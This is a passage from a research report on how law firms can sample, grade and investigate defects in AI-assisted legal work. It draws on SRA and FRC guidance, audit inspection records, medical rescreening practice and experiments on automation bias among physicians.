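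The SRA published new supervision guidance on 12 June 2026 in response to the judgment. The guidance grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, but the passage on AI in the SRA's *Effective supervision* is two short paragraphs. It says firms should consider how to supervise AI-assisted work effectively in practice, ensure people review the outputs with appropriate scrutiny and judgement, and keep an authorised individual ultimately responsible. It doesn't specify how many outputs to read or when. *Lawyers Covered* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm RPC, complained later that month that solicitors were navigating AI largely without detailed guidance from their regulator.

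The parts of the guidance about supervising people are more useful to a firm planning a review. The SRA wants supervisors to see enough of a person's work to judge its overall quality and notice patterns that single items wouldn't reveal. For broadly low-risk and standardised work, a small sample may be enough, provided it includes work the person didn't ask the supervisor to look at. The same condition makes sense for an agent that refers uncertain cases to a solicitor. If the solicitor reads only those cases, she will never see the ones where the agent was wrong but raised no query.

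The SRA's fictional case studies show when sampling is unacceptable. Firm K handles a large volume of high-risk work through junior staff, and its supervisors check a small sample because they can't realistically see every file. The SRA would not consider this effective, and says a firm with that business model should pay for enough supervision. At Firm H, a solicitor with her own caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months, which the SRA also rejects. By these standards, the invented law firm that reads 50 of 2,000 files after each quarter would probably fail if it had no other supervision. It needs somebody to supervise the work as it happens, and can then use cold review to check how well that supervision works.

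Another case study resembles the story of the wholesaler's liability clause, but doesn't involve AI. Six paralegals at a conveyancing firm use a detailed template to advise clients on leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but the firm doesn't update the template, and the paralegals don't realise that they need to read the leases too. The partner in charge samples none of their current work and ignores the first complaints. Nobody notices the problem for more than five years, and the firm has to compensate its clients and pay a £15,000 fine. Even a small sample of these files would have contained the error, but a reviewer would have caught it only by comparing the advice with the lease.

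Firms also have to be able to show what supervision they arranged for each area of work, and why. The SRA suggests records of file reviews as one form of evidence. According to Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), AI makes this more pressing because it increases scrutiny of whether firms can show that they control the systems that deliver their services.

### Drawing the files and choosing the reviewer

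RICS, the FRC and the SRA each deal with parts of a file review, but a firm that wants a complete procedure has to put it together itself, particularly the grading of defects and the look-back. The invented law firm's 50 files include the wholesaler's contract and a letter advising a café owner about a 60-page lease. An agent summarised the lease, and a solicitor turned the summary into the letter.

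Before any of this, the firm has to build its sampling frame. The log supplies most of the AI-assisted matters, but it misses work done with tools that don't write to it. RICS requires its firms to keep a register of every AI system that materially affects their services, with its purpose and date of first use. If the law firm kept a similar register, it could compare it with the log to find approved tools that leave no entries. This wouldn't expose a solicitor who secretly uses a public chatbot. To look for such use, the firm can draw a few files from the matters that supposedly involved no AI and ask the people who worked on them how they produced the documents. This is a rough check, because even if ten such files showed no trace of AI, there could still be unrecorded use in about a quarter of the supposedly AI-free matters.

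The firm draws the 50 files at random after the quarter ends and records the method so that someone else could repeat the draw. It should copy the files straight away, because people tend to tidy a file once they know a colleague will read it. If a file is incomplete or hard to follow, the reviewer should record that as a finding. Replacing it with an easier file would bias the sample towards well-kept files, which probably also contain fewer mistakes.

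To keep file reviews independent, a law firm can adopt the auditors' rule that nobody inspects work they did or reviewed themselves. For AI-assisted matters, it makes sense to also exclude the people who write the agent's prompts or maintain the precedent bank, since the review may well become a review of their work. A sole practitioner who wants an independent reviewer will have to pay someone from outside. The reviewer also has to know the area of law. In one SRA case study, a lawyer whose qualified experience was in criminal litigation supervises a consumer claims team, and some of the team send out letters that ignore information already on file.

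Even in a large firm, an independent reviewer can miss mistakes that only someone who knows the client would see. For this reason, the FRC suggests that the reviewer for the board-minutes tool be a member of the audit team who understands the company. A cold reviewer lacks this knowledge, but she can get some of it by reading the client's instructions and emails before she looks at anything the agent produced.

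### Reopening the sources

The FRC sorts deficient output from language models into five categories, which work well as a checklist for a file review. The examples from the café owner's letter are invented.

| Deficiency | What it means | Example in the letter | What the reviewer must open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The model fabricated information. | The letter mentions a right to sublet under clause 14.3, but the lease has no clause 14.3. | The source that the letter cites. For a court case, this means the judgment itself. |
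| Omission | Information that should be there is absent. | The tenant has to pay for roof repairs, and the letter never mentions them. | All the source documents, and the client's instructions. |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of the source. | The rent can only rise at each review. According to the letter, it will "follow the market". | The passage behind each important statement, and the text around it. |
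| Faulty reasoning | An argument or conclusion is illogical or unsupported. | Notice to renew is due six months before 24 June. The letter gives the deadline as 24 January instead of 24 December. | The facts and rules behind the conclusion, so that she can work it out again. |
| Inconsistency | The output conflicts with itself, or with earlier output for no good reason. | The annual rent is £48,000 on page one and £84,000 on page three. | The whole letter, and any earlier drafts and advice. |

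From the letter alone, the reviewer could be sure of only one of these five mistakes, the conflicting rents, and she would need the lease to find out which figure was right. An experienced solicitor might also suspect that the 24 January deadline was wrong, but nothing in the letter would suggest to her that the roof repairs were missing.

Auditors test whether the entries in a company's accounts are genuine by picking entries and tracing them back to invoices and other source documents. To test whether the accounts are complete, they start with the source documents and check that each one was recorded. Checking the letter's citations against the lease is like the first test. A reviewer doing this will find the invented clause 14.3 but not the missing roof repairs, because the letter has no sentence about the roof to check.

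To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the lease. Ideally she reads it before the letter, writes down what a café owner would need to know, and then compares her list with the advice. The FRC describes a similar check for AI-generated lists of audit risks, where the reviewer may identify the potential risks herself and compare the results. This order should also reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output, because she forms her own view before she sees the agent's.

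Citations can make AI-assisted work both easier and harder to review. The FRC's board-minutes tool divides the minutes into numbered segments and must cite a segment for everything in its summary. This reduces the risk of hallucination and helps a reviewer find the relevant passage quickly. But the citations also direct her to the passages the model used, and she has to look elsewhere to find what it left out.

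Reading a 60-page lease will take up much of the 90 minutes that the hypothetical firm allows for each file. If the reviewer can't read all of it, she can pick several pages at random, check whether the letter deals properly with their contents, and spend the rest of her time checking the letter's most important statements. The random pages give her some chance of finding an omission. She should record which method she used, because finding no errors in the citations is no evidence that the letter was complete.

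Sometimes the AI's output is fine but a person misuses it. The FRC gives the example of a tool that looks for leases in a set of contracts. An auditor takes its output for a complete summary of the contracts and so never looks for other obligations. A reviewer who only compared the output with the contracts would find nothing wrong. In the café owner's case, the reviewer should therefore compare the agent's summary with the letter, and the letter with what the client asked. The SRA also wants anyone checking legal work to check whether staff followed the firm's policies, such as those on sign-off, whether the work raised any ethical issues, and whether the file documents key actions. These checks matter just as much when a person wrote the letter.

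### Grading the defect and finding its cause

The firm needs a scale for grading defects. A simple one would separate defects that could lose the client money or legal rights, those that need correcting but are unlikely to do much harm, and those that affect only style or record-keeping. The grade should reflect the possible effect on the client, which can be very different from how bad the mistake looks. The letter that leaves out the roof repairs is fluent and well organised, but the omission could cost the café owner tens of thousands of pounds. A garbled sentence on the last page is more embarrassing but may not affect the client at all.

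Along with the grade, the reviewer should note whether a deadline is approaching and whether other files might have the same defect, since this determines what the firm does next. It also helps to have two reviewers grade some of the same files separately. If they often disagree, a change in the number of serious defects between quarters may only reflect who reviewed the files.

Finding the cause is harder, because several different faults can produce the same letter. Suppose the clause about roof repairs is in a schedule at the back of the lease. The four possible explanations below all correspond to risks the FRC describes.

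| Why the letter omits the roof repairs | What the log contains | Where to look back | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The solicitor didn't upload the schedule. | The schedule is not among the agent's inputs. | Other lease matters with missing attachments, starting with the same solicitor's. | The instructions for uploading documents, or an automatic check for missing parts. |
| The prompt asked only for "key commercial terms". | The wording of the prompt. | Every matter that used this prompt. | The prompt. |
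| The agent found the clause, then lost it while condensing its own notes. | The clause is in an early draft but not in the final summary. | Long documents that the agent summarised in stages. | The sequence of steps, or the point at which a person checks them. |
| The model overlooked the clause. | The schedule is among the inputs, but no draft mentions repairs. | A new sample of long leases. | The model, or the amount of human review for long leases. |

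Without a log that keeps inputs and intermediate drafts, the firm might not be able to tell these apart, and could spend weeks rewriting a prompt when the problem was a missing attachment. Running the agent again on the same lease also helps, but one correct answer doesn't show that the agent is reliable, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. If the agent omits the clause in four runs out of ten, the problem is likely to recur, and the firm knows roughly how often.

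The firm should also ask why the solicitor didn't notice the omission. Perhaps she had 30 letters to approve that afternoon, or thought someone else had compared the summary with the lease. If so, fixing the agent will prevent the same omission, but she will probably miss the next mistake too.

### Correcting the client's position, looking back and changing the tool

The firm shouldn't wait to find the cause before correcting the client's position. If the café owner hasn't signed the lease, the firm can phone her the same day, and she can still negotiate over the roof. If she has signed, the firm needs to explain the mistake, work out what it could cost her, and consider whether to offer compensation and notify its insurer. The firm can also stop using the agent for lease summaries, or have a solicitor read every lease in full, until it knows how far the problem extends.

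The look-back should start from the date the fault began, which may be well before the quarter under review. In the wholesaler's case, the firm replaced the liability clause in January, so any contract since then might contain the old version. That includes contracts still in progress, which won't be on a list of closed files. The firm should check those first, because it can correct a draft without asking anyone's permission. In the SRA's conveyancing example, the firm would have to go back more than five years, to the day the developer changed its terms.

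If the model simply missed a clause, the log has no version number to search for. The firm can then draw a second sample from long leases only and, if the defect is common among them, read all the rest. This is expensive, but the firm can limit the cost by starting with clients who still have time to act.

The last step is to change the tool or the instructions. Deleting an old clause from the precedent bank takes a minute, though the firm should also make someone responsible for doing this in future. In the SRA's case study about the consumer claims team, the changes are much larger, and the firm still has to pay a £30,000 fine. It hires three more qualified and experienced lawyers, retrains the paralegals on when to ask for help, and has supervisors check a random selection of each handler's live files every month. Checking live files lets supervisors correct some mistakes before they do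 any damage.

Changing a prompt or a model is riskier than deleting a clause, because a change that improves lease summaries could make other documents worse. The FRC's suggestion to certify a tool again after problems or material updates is therefore a good one. The firm can keep the defective files from its reviews as test cases and run each new version of the agent on them before anyone uses it for clients. It should also test other kinds of work, because the defective files only test for mistakes it already knew about.

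After a big change, the firm may want to go back to reading every output for a while. Garfield.Law, a firm authorised by the SRA in 2025 that helps clients recover small debts, started by reading every output and planned to move to risk-based sampling later. Debt claims are fairly standardised, so the plan seems consistent with the SRA's view that a small sample can be enough for low-risk work. But issuing a claim is a formal step in litigation, and after *Mazur* a solicitor has to be able to show that they directed and controlled it.

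Checking every output for a period also helps a firm decide how much to sample afterwards. By the rule of three, a hypothetical run of 300 outputs without an error would suggest an error rate below about 1%. If Garfield.Law switched to a new model or took on a new type of dispute, it would make sense for a person to read every output again until the firm had a similar run without errors.

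## Inspection records from auditing, law and medicine

Regulators and firms have sampled finished professional work for decades, and some publish the results. Nearly all of this evidence concerns work by people. The FRC, for instance, saw only limited use of generative AI on the audits it inspected in the past year. The defect rates below are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI agent makes mistakes. They are more useful for understanding review itself, especially how much a defect rate depends on who picks the files and who grades them.

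### British audits

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* covers 116 audits, mainly of listed companies, banks and insurers. FRC inspectors chose most of them because the company was risky or important to the market, and read only the parts of each audit that mattered most to the accounts. They graded 79% of the audits as good or needing limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The figure was 83% at the six largest firms but 46% at the others, where the inspectors read only 13 audits. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten.

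The most common findings concerned impairment, or whether a company should write down assets that have lost value. Inspectors had findings in 49% of the audits where they looked at impairment, compared with 24% for revenue. Usually the auditor hadn't properly evaluated or challenged management's assumptions. This kind of defect is hard to see in the file, which contains both the forecast and the auditor's tick beside it. A reviewer has to know the subject to ask whether the auditor should have accepted the forecast, and the same would be true if an AI agent had accepted it.

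This year the FRC also sampled lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between these and the high-risk ones. This somewhat weakens the case for concentrating review on risky files. The FRC judges risk largely by the company being audited, so a law firm with better information about where its AI agent struggles may be better at picking out weak files. Even so, the finding is a good reason to include some files chosen purely at random.

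The FRC also publishes the results of the largest firms' own cold reviews. Two of those firms are compared here. The percentages are the share of audits given the best grade, which for the FRC and BDO includes audits that needed limited improvements.

| Firm | Firm's own reviews, 2024 | Firm's own reviews, 2025 | FRC inspections, 2024/25 | FRC inspections, 2025/26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
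| BDO | 67% of 82 | 89% of 119 | 50% of 14 | 50% of 14 |
| Deloitte | 94% of 128 | 93% of 113 | 95% of 20 | 90% of 20 |

Deloitte's reviewers and the FRC's roughly agree. At BDO, the firm's own pass rate rose by 22 points while the FRC's stayed at 50%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If 89% of the audits open to the FRC had been good enough, a random draw of 14 would include seven or more bad ones about once in 3,000 draws. But the FRC doesn't draw at random, and it warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the reviewers work and grade differently. BDO explains that it has introduced extra reviews while audits are in progress, and that the full benefit will appear in later inspections. This may be right, but the FRC criticised BDO for concluding that its deficiencies weren't pervasive without sufficiently justifying this from its own file reviews and other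 evidence.

A firm that reviews AI-assisted matters internally could have the same problem without knowing it. It can check inexpensively by having an outsider grade some of the same files without seeing the first reviewer's grades. Because both reviewers read identical files, any disagreement is about the grading.

Researchers who compare internal and outside reviews have to account for the fact that the two cover different files. In *Monitoring Quality of Group Audits*, a study of work that foreign audit firms did on parts of American companies, Downey, Boland and Bedard found that firms aim their internal reviews at larger and more complex work, and at countries with weaker regulation and less experience of American audits. A high defect rate in internal reviews may simply mean that the firm chose files that were more likely to have defects. In a related paper, *The Role of Engagement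 Characteristics in Internal Quality Reviews and PCAOB Inspections*, Downey, Boland and Bedard correct for this by modelling both how files are selected and what reviewers find in them.

Inspection results can also mislead because people often know which file the reviewer will read. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi report that internal inspections at large audit firms are often predictable, and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that inspectors later select. The extra effort makes a good rating more likely. There was some evidence that the client's financial reporting also improved that year, so the effort did more than improve the rating. But it makes the inspected files better than the rest, so the firm's measured defect rate is too low. Sampling from closed AI-assisted matters avoids most of this problem, provided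 nobody can guess in advance which matters the firm will choose.

### American audits and the sudden fall in defects

The PCAOB inspects the largest American audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years, according to its *Inspection Procedures*. In 2024, PCAOB staff reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms. They choose audits largely by risk and pick some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The Part I.A deficiency rate, which gets the most attention, is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support the audit opinion. Across all firms, it rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024, as Ho reports in *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*.

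At the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the rate was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, when inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each firm. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an essay on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance produced the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The essay suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and firms can challenge draft findings in private before the reports come out. The essay acknowledges that this explanation is speculation about a confidential process.

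Inspectors still find defects. BDO USA and Grant Thornton had defect rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters. In a separate programme for audits of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected that year, as Bloomberg Tax reports in *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That programme covered 103 audits at 61 firms, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026). These figures are evidence against general leniency, but not against the leniency towards the biggest and most influential firms that the essay alleges.

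A simple equation explains why the published rates can't settle this. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, a proposal for a study, write the rate of reported deficiencies as

r = q × π

where π is the chance that the work is deficient and q is the chance that the regulator detects and reports a deficiency that exists. Suppose q is 80%. A reported rate of 20% then means that 25% of the inspected audits are deficient, and a fall to 8% means that only 10% are. But if 25% of audits were still deficient and q had dropped to 32%, the reported rate would also be 8%.

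The rate of findings in a law firm's cold review is likewise the defect rate multiplied by the reviewers' sensitivity. A fall in quarterly findings could mean that the firm's agent has improved, or that its reviewers are tired, rushed or reluctant to criticise. The firm is better placed than the public to find out which, because it can add a few old files with known defects to each quarter's batch and check whether the reviewers still catch them.

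In most cases, an audit deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's financial statements are materially misstated, according to the PCAOB's (2026) report on Deloitte. Inspectors found deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an industry body, counted 4,668 inspections of annually inspected firms from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors found 1,451 of the audits deficient, or about 31%, but only 37 led to a major restatement of the accounts, as NACD, an association of company directors, reports. In 2025 there was one restatement across 312 audits at the six largest firms, according to CAQ (2026).

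The industry goes too far in concluding that inspections confirm the auditor's opinion 99% of the time, because inspectors read only parts of each audit and a company restates its accounts only if someone discovers the error. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* itself cautions that the results may not represent a firm's audits overall. But the gap between 31% and 1% shows why firms that review AI-assisted work need to grade their findings, because a total that includes every undocumented check is a poor measure of how many clients have received bad advice.

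### Whether inspected auditors improve

There is reasonable evidence that auditors respond to inspection findings. Aobdia, in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, found that when inspectors report a deficiency, audit firms put more effort into that client's later audits and into uninspected audits by the same office or partner. Where inspectors found nothing, effort and the quality of the client's financial reporting later declined. Aobdia and Petacchi found a similar pattern in internal inspections. Teams went back to their earlier level of effort after a good rating and did more work in future years after a bad one. After a bad rating, the client's financial reporting improved only where the PCAOB hadn't judged the internal inspection programme deficient.

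So for people, a clean review can be mildly harmful. Auditors seem to learn what standard inspectors will accept and work close to it. A solicitor who approves an AI agent's drafts might well become less careful after a clean quarter too, and 50 clean files wouldn't justify that.

Researchers can observe an auditor's hours much more easily than the rigour of the testing, and more effort isn't necessarily better work. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) provides more direct evidence of quality. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of companies' internal controls, auditors later issued more adverse opinions on those controls. The additional adverse opinions went to companies that deserved them, so auditors weren't just being more cautious with everyone. Audit fees also rose.

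It's harder to say how much of the improvement was caused by inspection. Inspectors choose risky audits, and an office they catch on an unusually bad file will probably do better next time even if nobody changes anything. Bad luck on one file shouldn't raise effort on another, so this is a less likely explanation for Aobdia's finding about uninspected audits. But a firm may have been about to retrain an office anyway, and clients also react to findings, sometimes by changing auditor. Liu and Matsuno add that existing studies can't distinguish auditors who fear this year's inspection from those who want to avoid closer scrutiny later. They plan to separate the two with a model of auditors' choices. Randomised trials of auditing avoid some of these problems, but most concern other kinds of work.

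BDO's record in Britain shows how little inspection can achieve if the firm is slow to act on it. The FRC has found its results unsatisfactory for five years running, and the same kinds of finding recur. One reason is that BDO has been late in analysing causes, so the next year's audit of the same company may be over before anyone knows what went wrong with the last one. In the latest round, the FRC looked at 11 audits in which BDO had made specific changes to improve quality, and four still needed improvement. BDO points out that none of the audits with its new real-time reviews needed *significant* improvement, but this is weak evidence that the reviews work, because only one of the 14 audits the FRC graded did.

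### Immigration files

The SRA's review of immigration firms was much smaller and more obviously selective. According to its *Immigration and asylum thematic review* (2022), the regulator sent a questionnaire to 70 firms and picked 40 whose answers either worried it or suggested they could offer interesting insights. It interviewed the head of immigration at each of the 40, then visited 38 of them. At each visit, it spoke to one fee earner (a lawyer or caseworker who handles clients' matters) and read two of that person's files. All 76 files date from before many law firms used generative AI.

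The SRA was satisfied overall with the quality of service. Its criticisms were largely about missing records. Only 29 of the 76 files contained evidence of supervision. Twelve files had no evidence that the client had been given a chance to check key documents such as witness statements, and 17 had no written record of a discussion about the strengths of the case. A missing note doesn't prove that nobody supervised the work, but in interviews, three fee earners and eight heads of department told the SRA that they received no supervision.

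Ten of the 40 firms faced possible disciplinary action, according to Legal Futures' *Quarter of firms in SRA review of immigration work face disciplinary action*. The SRA's own account gives no total, but it lists the reasons for referral. Five firms were referred over the supervision of staff the SRA didn't directly authorise, four over training records, one over a cash payment, and an unstated number over missing or faulty information for clients about complaints. These add up to more than ten, so some firms must have been referred for more than one reason. The SRA had chosen some of the 40 firms because they looked worrying, so the proportion referred isn't a reliable estimate for immigration firms in general.

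An inspector can tell from two files that a firm keeps no supervision notes, because that failing tends to appear on every file, but two files are far too few to rule out bad advice. If one in five of a fee earner's matters contained a serious mistake, two randomly chosen files would both be sound 64% of the time.

The part of the SRA's review most relevant to firms that use AI covers the firms' own file audits. Almost all the firms said they ran these every month, including on open matters. But the SRA found that firms needed to choose more representative files, check the legal work as well as the administration, and make sure that the fee earner saw the result. Some fee earners didn't understand what the audits were for. A firm's monthly reviews of its AI-assisted matters could have the same weaknesses, even if every form were completed.

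The SRA published new guidance and promised a follow-up. For *A thematic review of asylum legal services*, it visited 25 firms, including five from the earlier review, and again read two files at each. According to EIN, an immigration law website, 62% of files had evidence of supervision, compared with 38% in the earlier review. The guidance may have helped, but the two figures aren't a before-and-after measurement because most of the firms were different and the second review covered only asylum work.

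The SRA found similar gaps when it reviewed firms that bring large numbers of consumer claims, such as flight delay claims. Of 50 files, 11 had no identity check on the client and 39 had no check against sanctions lists, according to New Law Journal's *Consumers at risk in large claims*. The SRA then made firms sign a declaration that they understood and followed its rules. Missing checks like these are process defects that software can find without a reviewer.

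### Cervical smears: 10% in full or all of them quickly

In 1988 the US Congress tightened the law on laboratories after newspaper reports that overworked technicians were missing cervical cancers. The resulting federal rules require a laboratory to rescreen at least 10% of the smears that its technologists read as negative. A supervisor or another suitably experienced person does the second reading. The selection must be random but also include women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and the laboratory can't report a selected woman's result until the second reading is complete. In this report's terms, the second reading is pre-release review for about one woman in ten and only a check on the laboratory for the rest.

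Rechecking a random sample misses most isolated errors. Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 smears as negative and 100 of them are abnormal. A random 10% will include about ten of the 100, and a second reader with a sensitivity of 70% will notice about seven of those. Drawing more of the sample from high-risk women will catch more if the missed abnormalities are concentrated among them.

British laboratories instead gave every negative smear a rapid second look, typically of about a minute. A quick look catches a smaller share of abnormalities than a full reading does, but it covers all 10,000 smears. If it caught even 30% of the missed abnormalities, it would find 30 women instead of seven, about four times as many. At one minute each, the rapid looks would take 167 hours, about twice the 83 hours needed for 1,000 full readings at five minutes each. These times and sensitivities are illustrative,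 but any quick look that caught more than 7% of the missed cases would find more of them than the 10% sample does.

This applies to AI-assisted work only where a quick look can reveal the defect. A solicitor might recognise a superseded clause in a few seconds, but she has to read the lease to discover that a letter omits a tenant's duty to repair the roof.

The American rules also require a laboratory to reread a woman's negative smears from the previous five years, if it still has them, when a new smear shows a serious abnormality. If it finds a discrepancy that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report. This is an efficient way to find old mistakes, since these women are much more likely than average to have had a missed abnormality. However, the review starts only after disease has appeared, and a reader who knows the outcome may see signs that a careful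 colleague could reasonably have missed. A law firm can likewise reread a client's earlier AI-assisted matters after a complaint or a lost case. It shouldn't use the results to estimate its general error rate, because the complaint or loss determined which matters were reread and may affect how reviewers judge them.

### Radiologists who score their colleagues

When radiologists read a new scan, they usually compare it with the patient's previous one. Under RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's review scheme, they also score how a colleague read the earlier one. The lowest score means they agree, the next means an understandable miss, and anything higher means the colleague missed something a radiologist should usually have caught. This adds little work, so departments can collect thousands of scores.

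Departments that use the scheme have typically reported serious disagreements on well under 1% of scans. When radiologists reread scans for research without seeing the first report, they disagree much more often. Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, because many research disagreements concern findings that matter little to the patient. But the scheme also gives people good reasons not to report disagreements. The reviewer sees her colleague's report, which makes it easier to agree. She may work with him every day, and she knows he will soon score her work. A department can also meet its quota fastest by scoring easy scans as agreements.

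Many departments have since moved to *peer learning*. Radiologists submit cases they think others could learn from, including good catches and misses, and the group discusses them without scoring anyone. This removes much of the reason to hide mistakes and lets the group address their causes. But the department can no longer measure its defect rate, because the cases aren't chosen at random. Although this is a loss in principle, the old rate was of little use because people had reason to keep it low.

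Reviewers of AI-assisted matters may find it easier to be frank because an agent won't take offence or score them in return, though the solicitor who approved the draft or the colleague who wrote the prompt might. A firm could grade a small random sample anonymously to estimate the defect rate, and also hold open discussions of interesting mistakes, wherever they come from.

### When one model works on every file

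Auditors and regulators sort their results by firm, office and partner because people's work tends to differ along those lines, as in the FRC's 83% and 46%. If every team in a law firm uses the same agent, a comparison between teams will mostly reflect how well solicitors instruct and check it. A fault in the model will appear at a similar rate in every team, so no team will stand out and the firm could easily mistake the fault for a normal level of error. This is another reason to group matters by tool, model version and template instead.

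Findings also affect agents differently from people. In Aobdia's study, one bad result made people more careful on audits that nobody had inspected. An agent's work stays the same after a reviewer criticises one of its files, until someone changes the model, the prompt or the documents it uses. The correction, or a new mistake, then affects every later matter. Cold review can therefore achieve more with agents than with people, but only in firms that act on the findings.

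They also have to act much faster than auditors do. The FRC published its latest results in July 2026, and nearly all the audits it inspected covered financial years that ended between June 2024 and May 2025. That delay is tolerable for an audit partner, who will probably still have the same habits a year later. But a law firm may have replaced its agent's model several times by then, so the findings would describe a system it no longer uses.

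Second readings in medicine rely on two people making somewhat different mistakes. If each reader independently misses 30% of abnormalities, only 9% get past both. If a firm has an AI model check documents that the same model drafted, it may repeat its own mistakes, and in the worst case the full 30% would still get through. Two solicitors with the same training would also make some of the same mistakes, but probably far fewer.

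## Experiments on reviewers and on the people reviewed

The number of defects in an inspection record depends on both how many exist and how many the inspectors notice. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by planting a known number of errors in a set of drafts. They can also choose at random who will face an inspection, to learn whether expecting one changes how people work. Most recent experiments on checking AI output involve doctors, and they mostly test the person who uses or approves the output rather than a cold reviewer who opens the file weeks later.

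### How many errors people catch

A doctor who approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient is in a similar position to the solicitor who approved the wholesaler's contract. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with each error, and they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, as epocrates reports. Their reviewer sensitivity was therefore 25% to 35%, at most half the 70% assumed in the earlier illustrative calculations. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

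A cold reviewer with 90 minutes for a file should do better than a doctor working through an inbox, and four errors are a small sample from which to draw a general figure. But the physicians knew they were in a study, which is usually a reason to take more care.

Even trained users seem to be misled by errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

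Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger still among physicians who read the wrong recommendation. The course wasn't enough to prevent the loss, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

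Pathologists seem to be much harder to mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Of these, 12 (10%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there were too few cases to be sure. It may have made the resulting errors worse.

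The gap may exist because a pathologist already has the tissue image in front of her, so checking the AI's answer is nearly the same work as making the diagnosis. A doctor reading a fluent message has to open the patient's record to find an error, and a solicitor has to open the lease. If this is right, a firm can raise reviewer sensitivity by putting the source next to the draft.

How well reviewers catch errors also depends on the type of error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which are easy to notice. Omissions may be particularly hard to identify, according to the review. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

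These figures may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. The physicians who answered messages faced errors in 22% of drafts, and the physicians in Pakistan faced them in half of their cases. A firm's defect rate is probably much lower, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evidence from everyday use would help, but studies of AI note-taking in clinics have mostly measured time and workload, as *From authoring to editing* points out, and not whether clinicians catch the errors.

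### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

The experimental support for reading the café owner's lease before the letter, as in the file review described earlier, is weaker than one might expect, although that order seems sensible.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after assessing a case themselves. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, not a significant difference. Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians scored without AI. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. It took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the AI-second group, though this could be due to chance.

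However, the researchers hadn't planted any errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as either group. Because following good advice early does no harm, a trial like this can't show much about which order is better when the AI is wrong, which is the situation a cold reviewer looks for.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

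In 48 decisions, the physician had first committed to the right answer and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23, giving up the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because they were already unsure of their own answer. Still, the result should worry a firm whose agent cites its sources. Citations also helped in the same experiment. When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they saw support for it and 34% if they didn't, so removing the citations would be a mistake. It would be better for the cold reviewer to write down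 her objections before she reads the agent's citations, and to record any she later drops. A colleague could then check the dropped objections, which should be few enough to check quickly.

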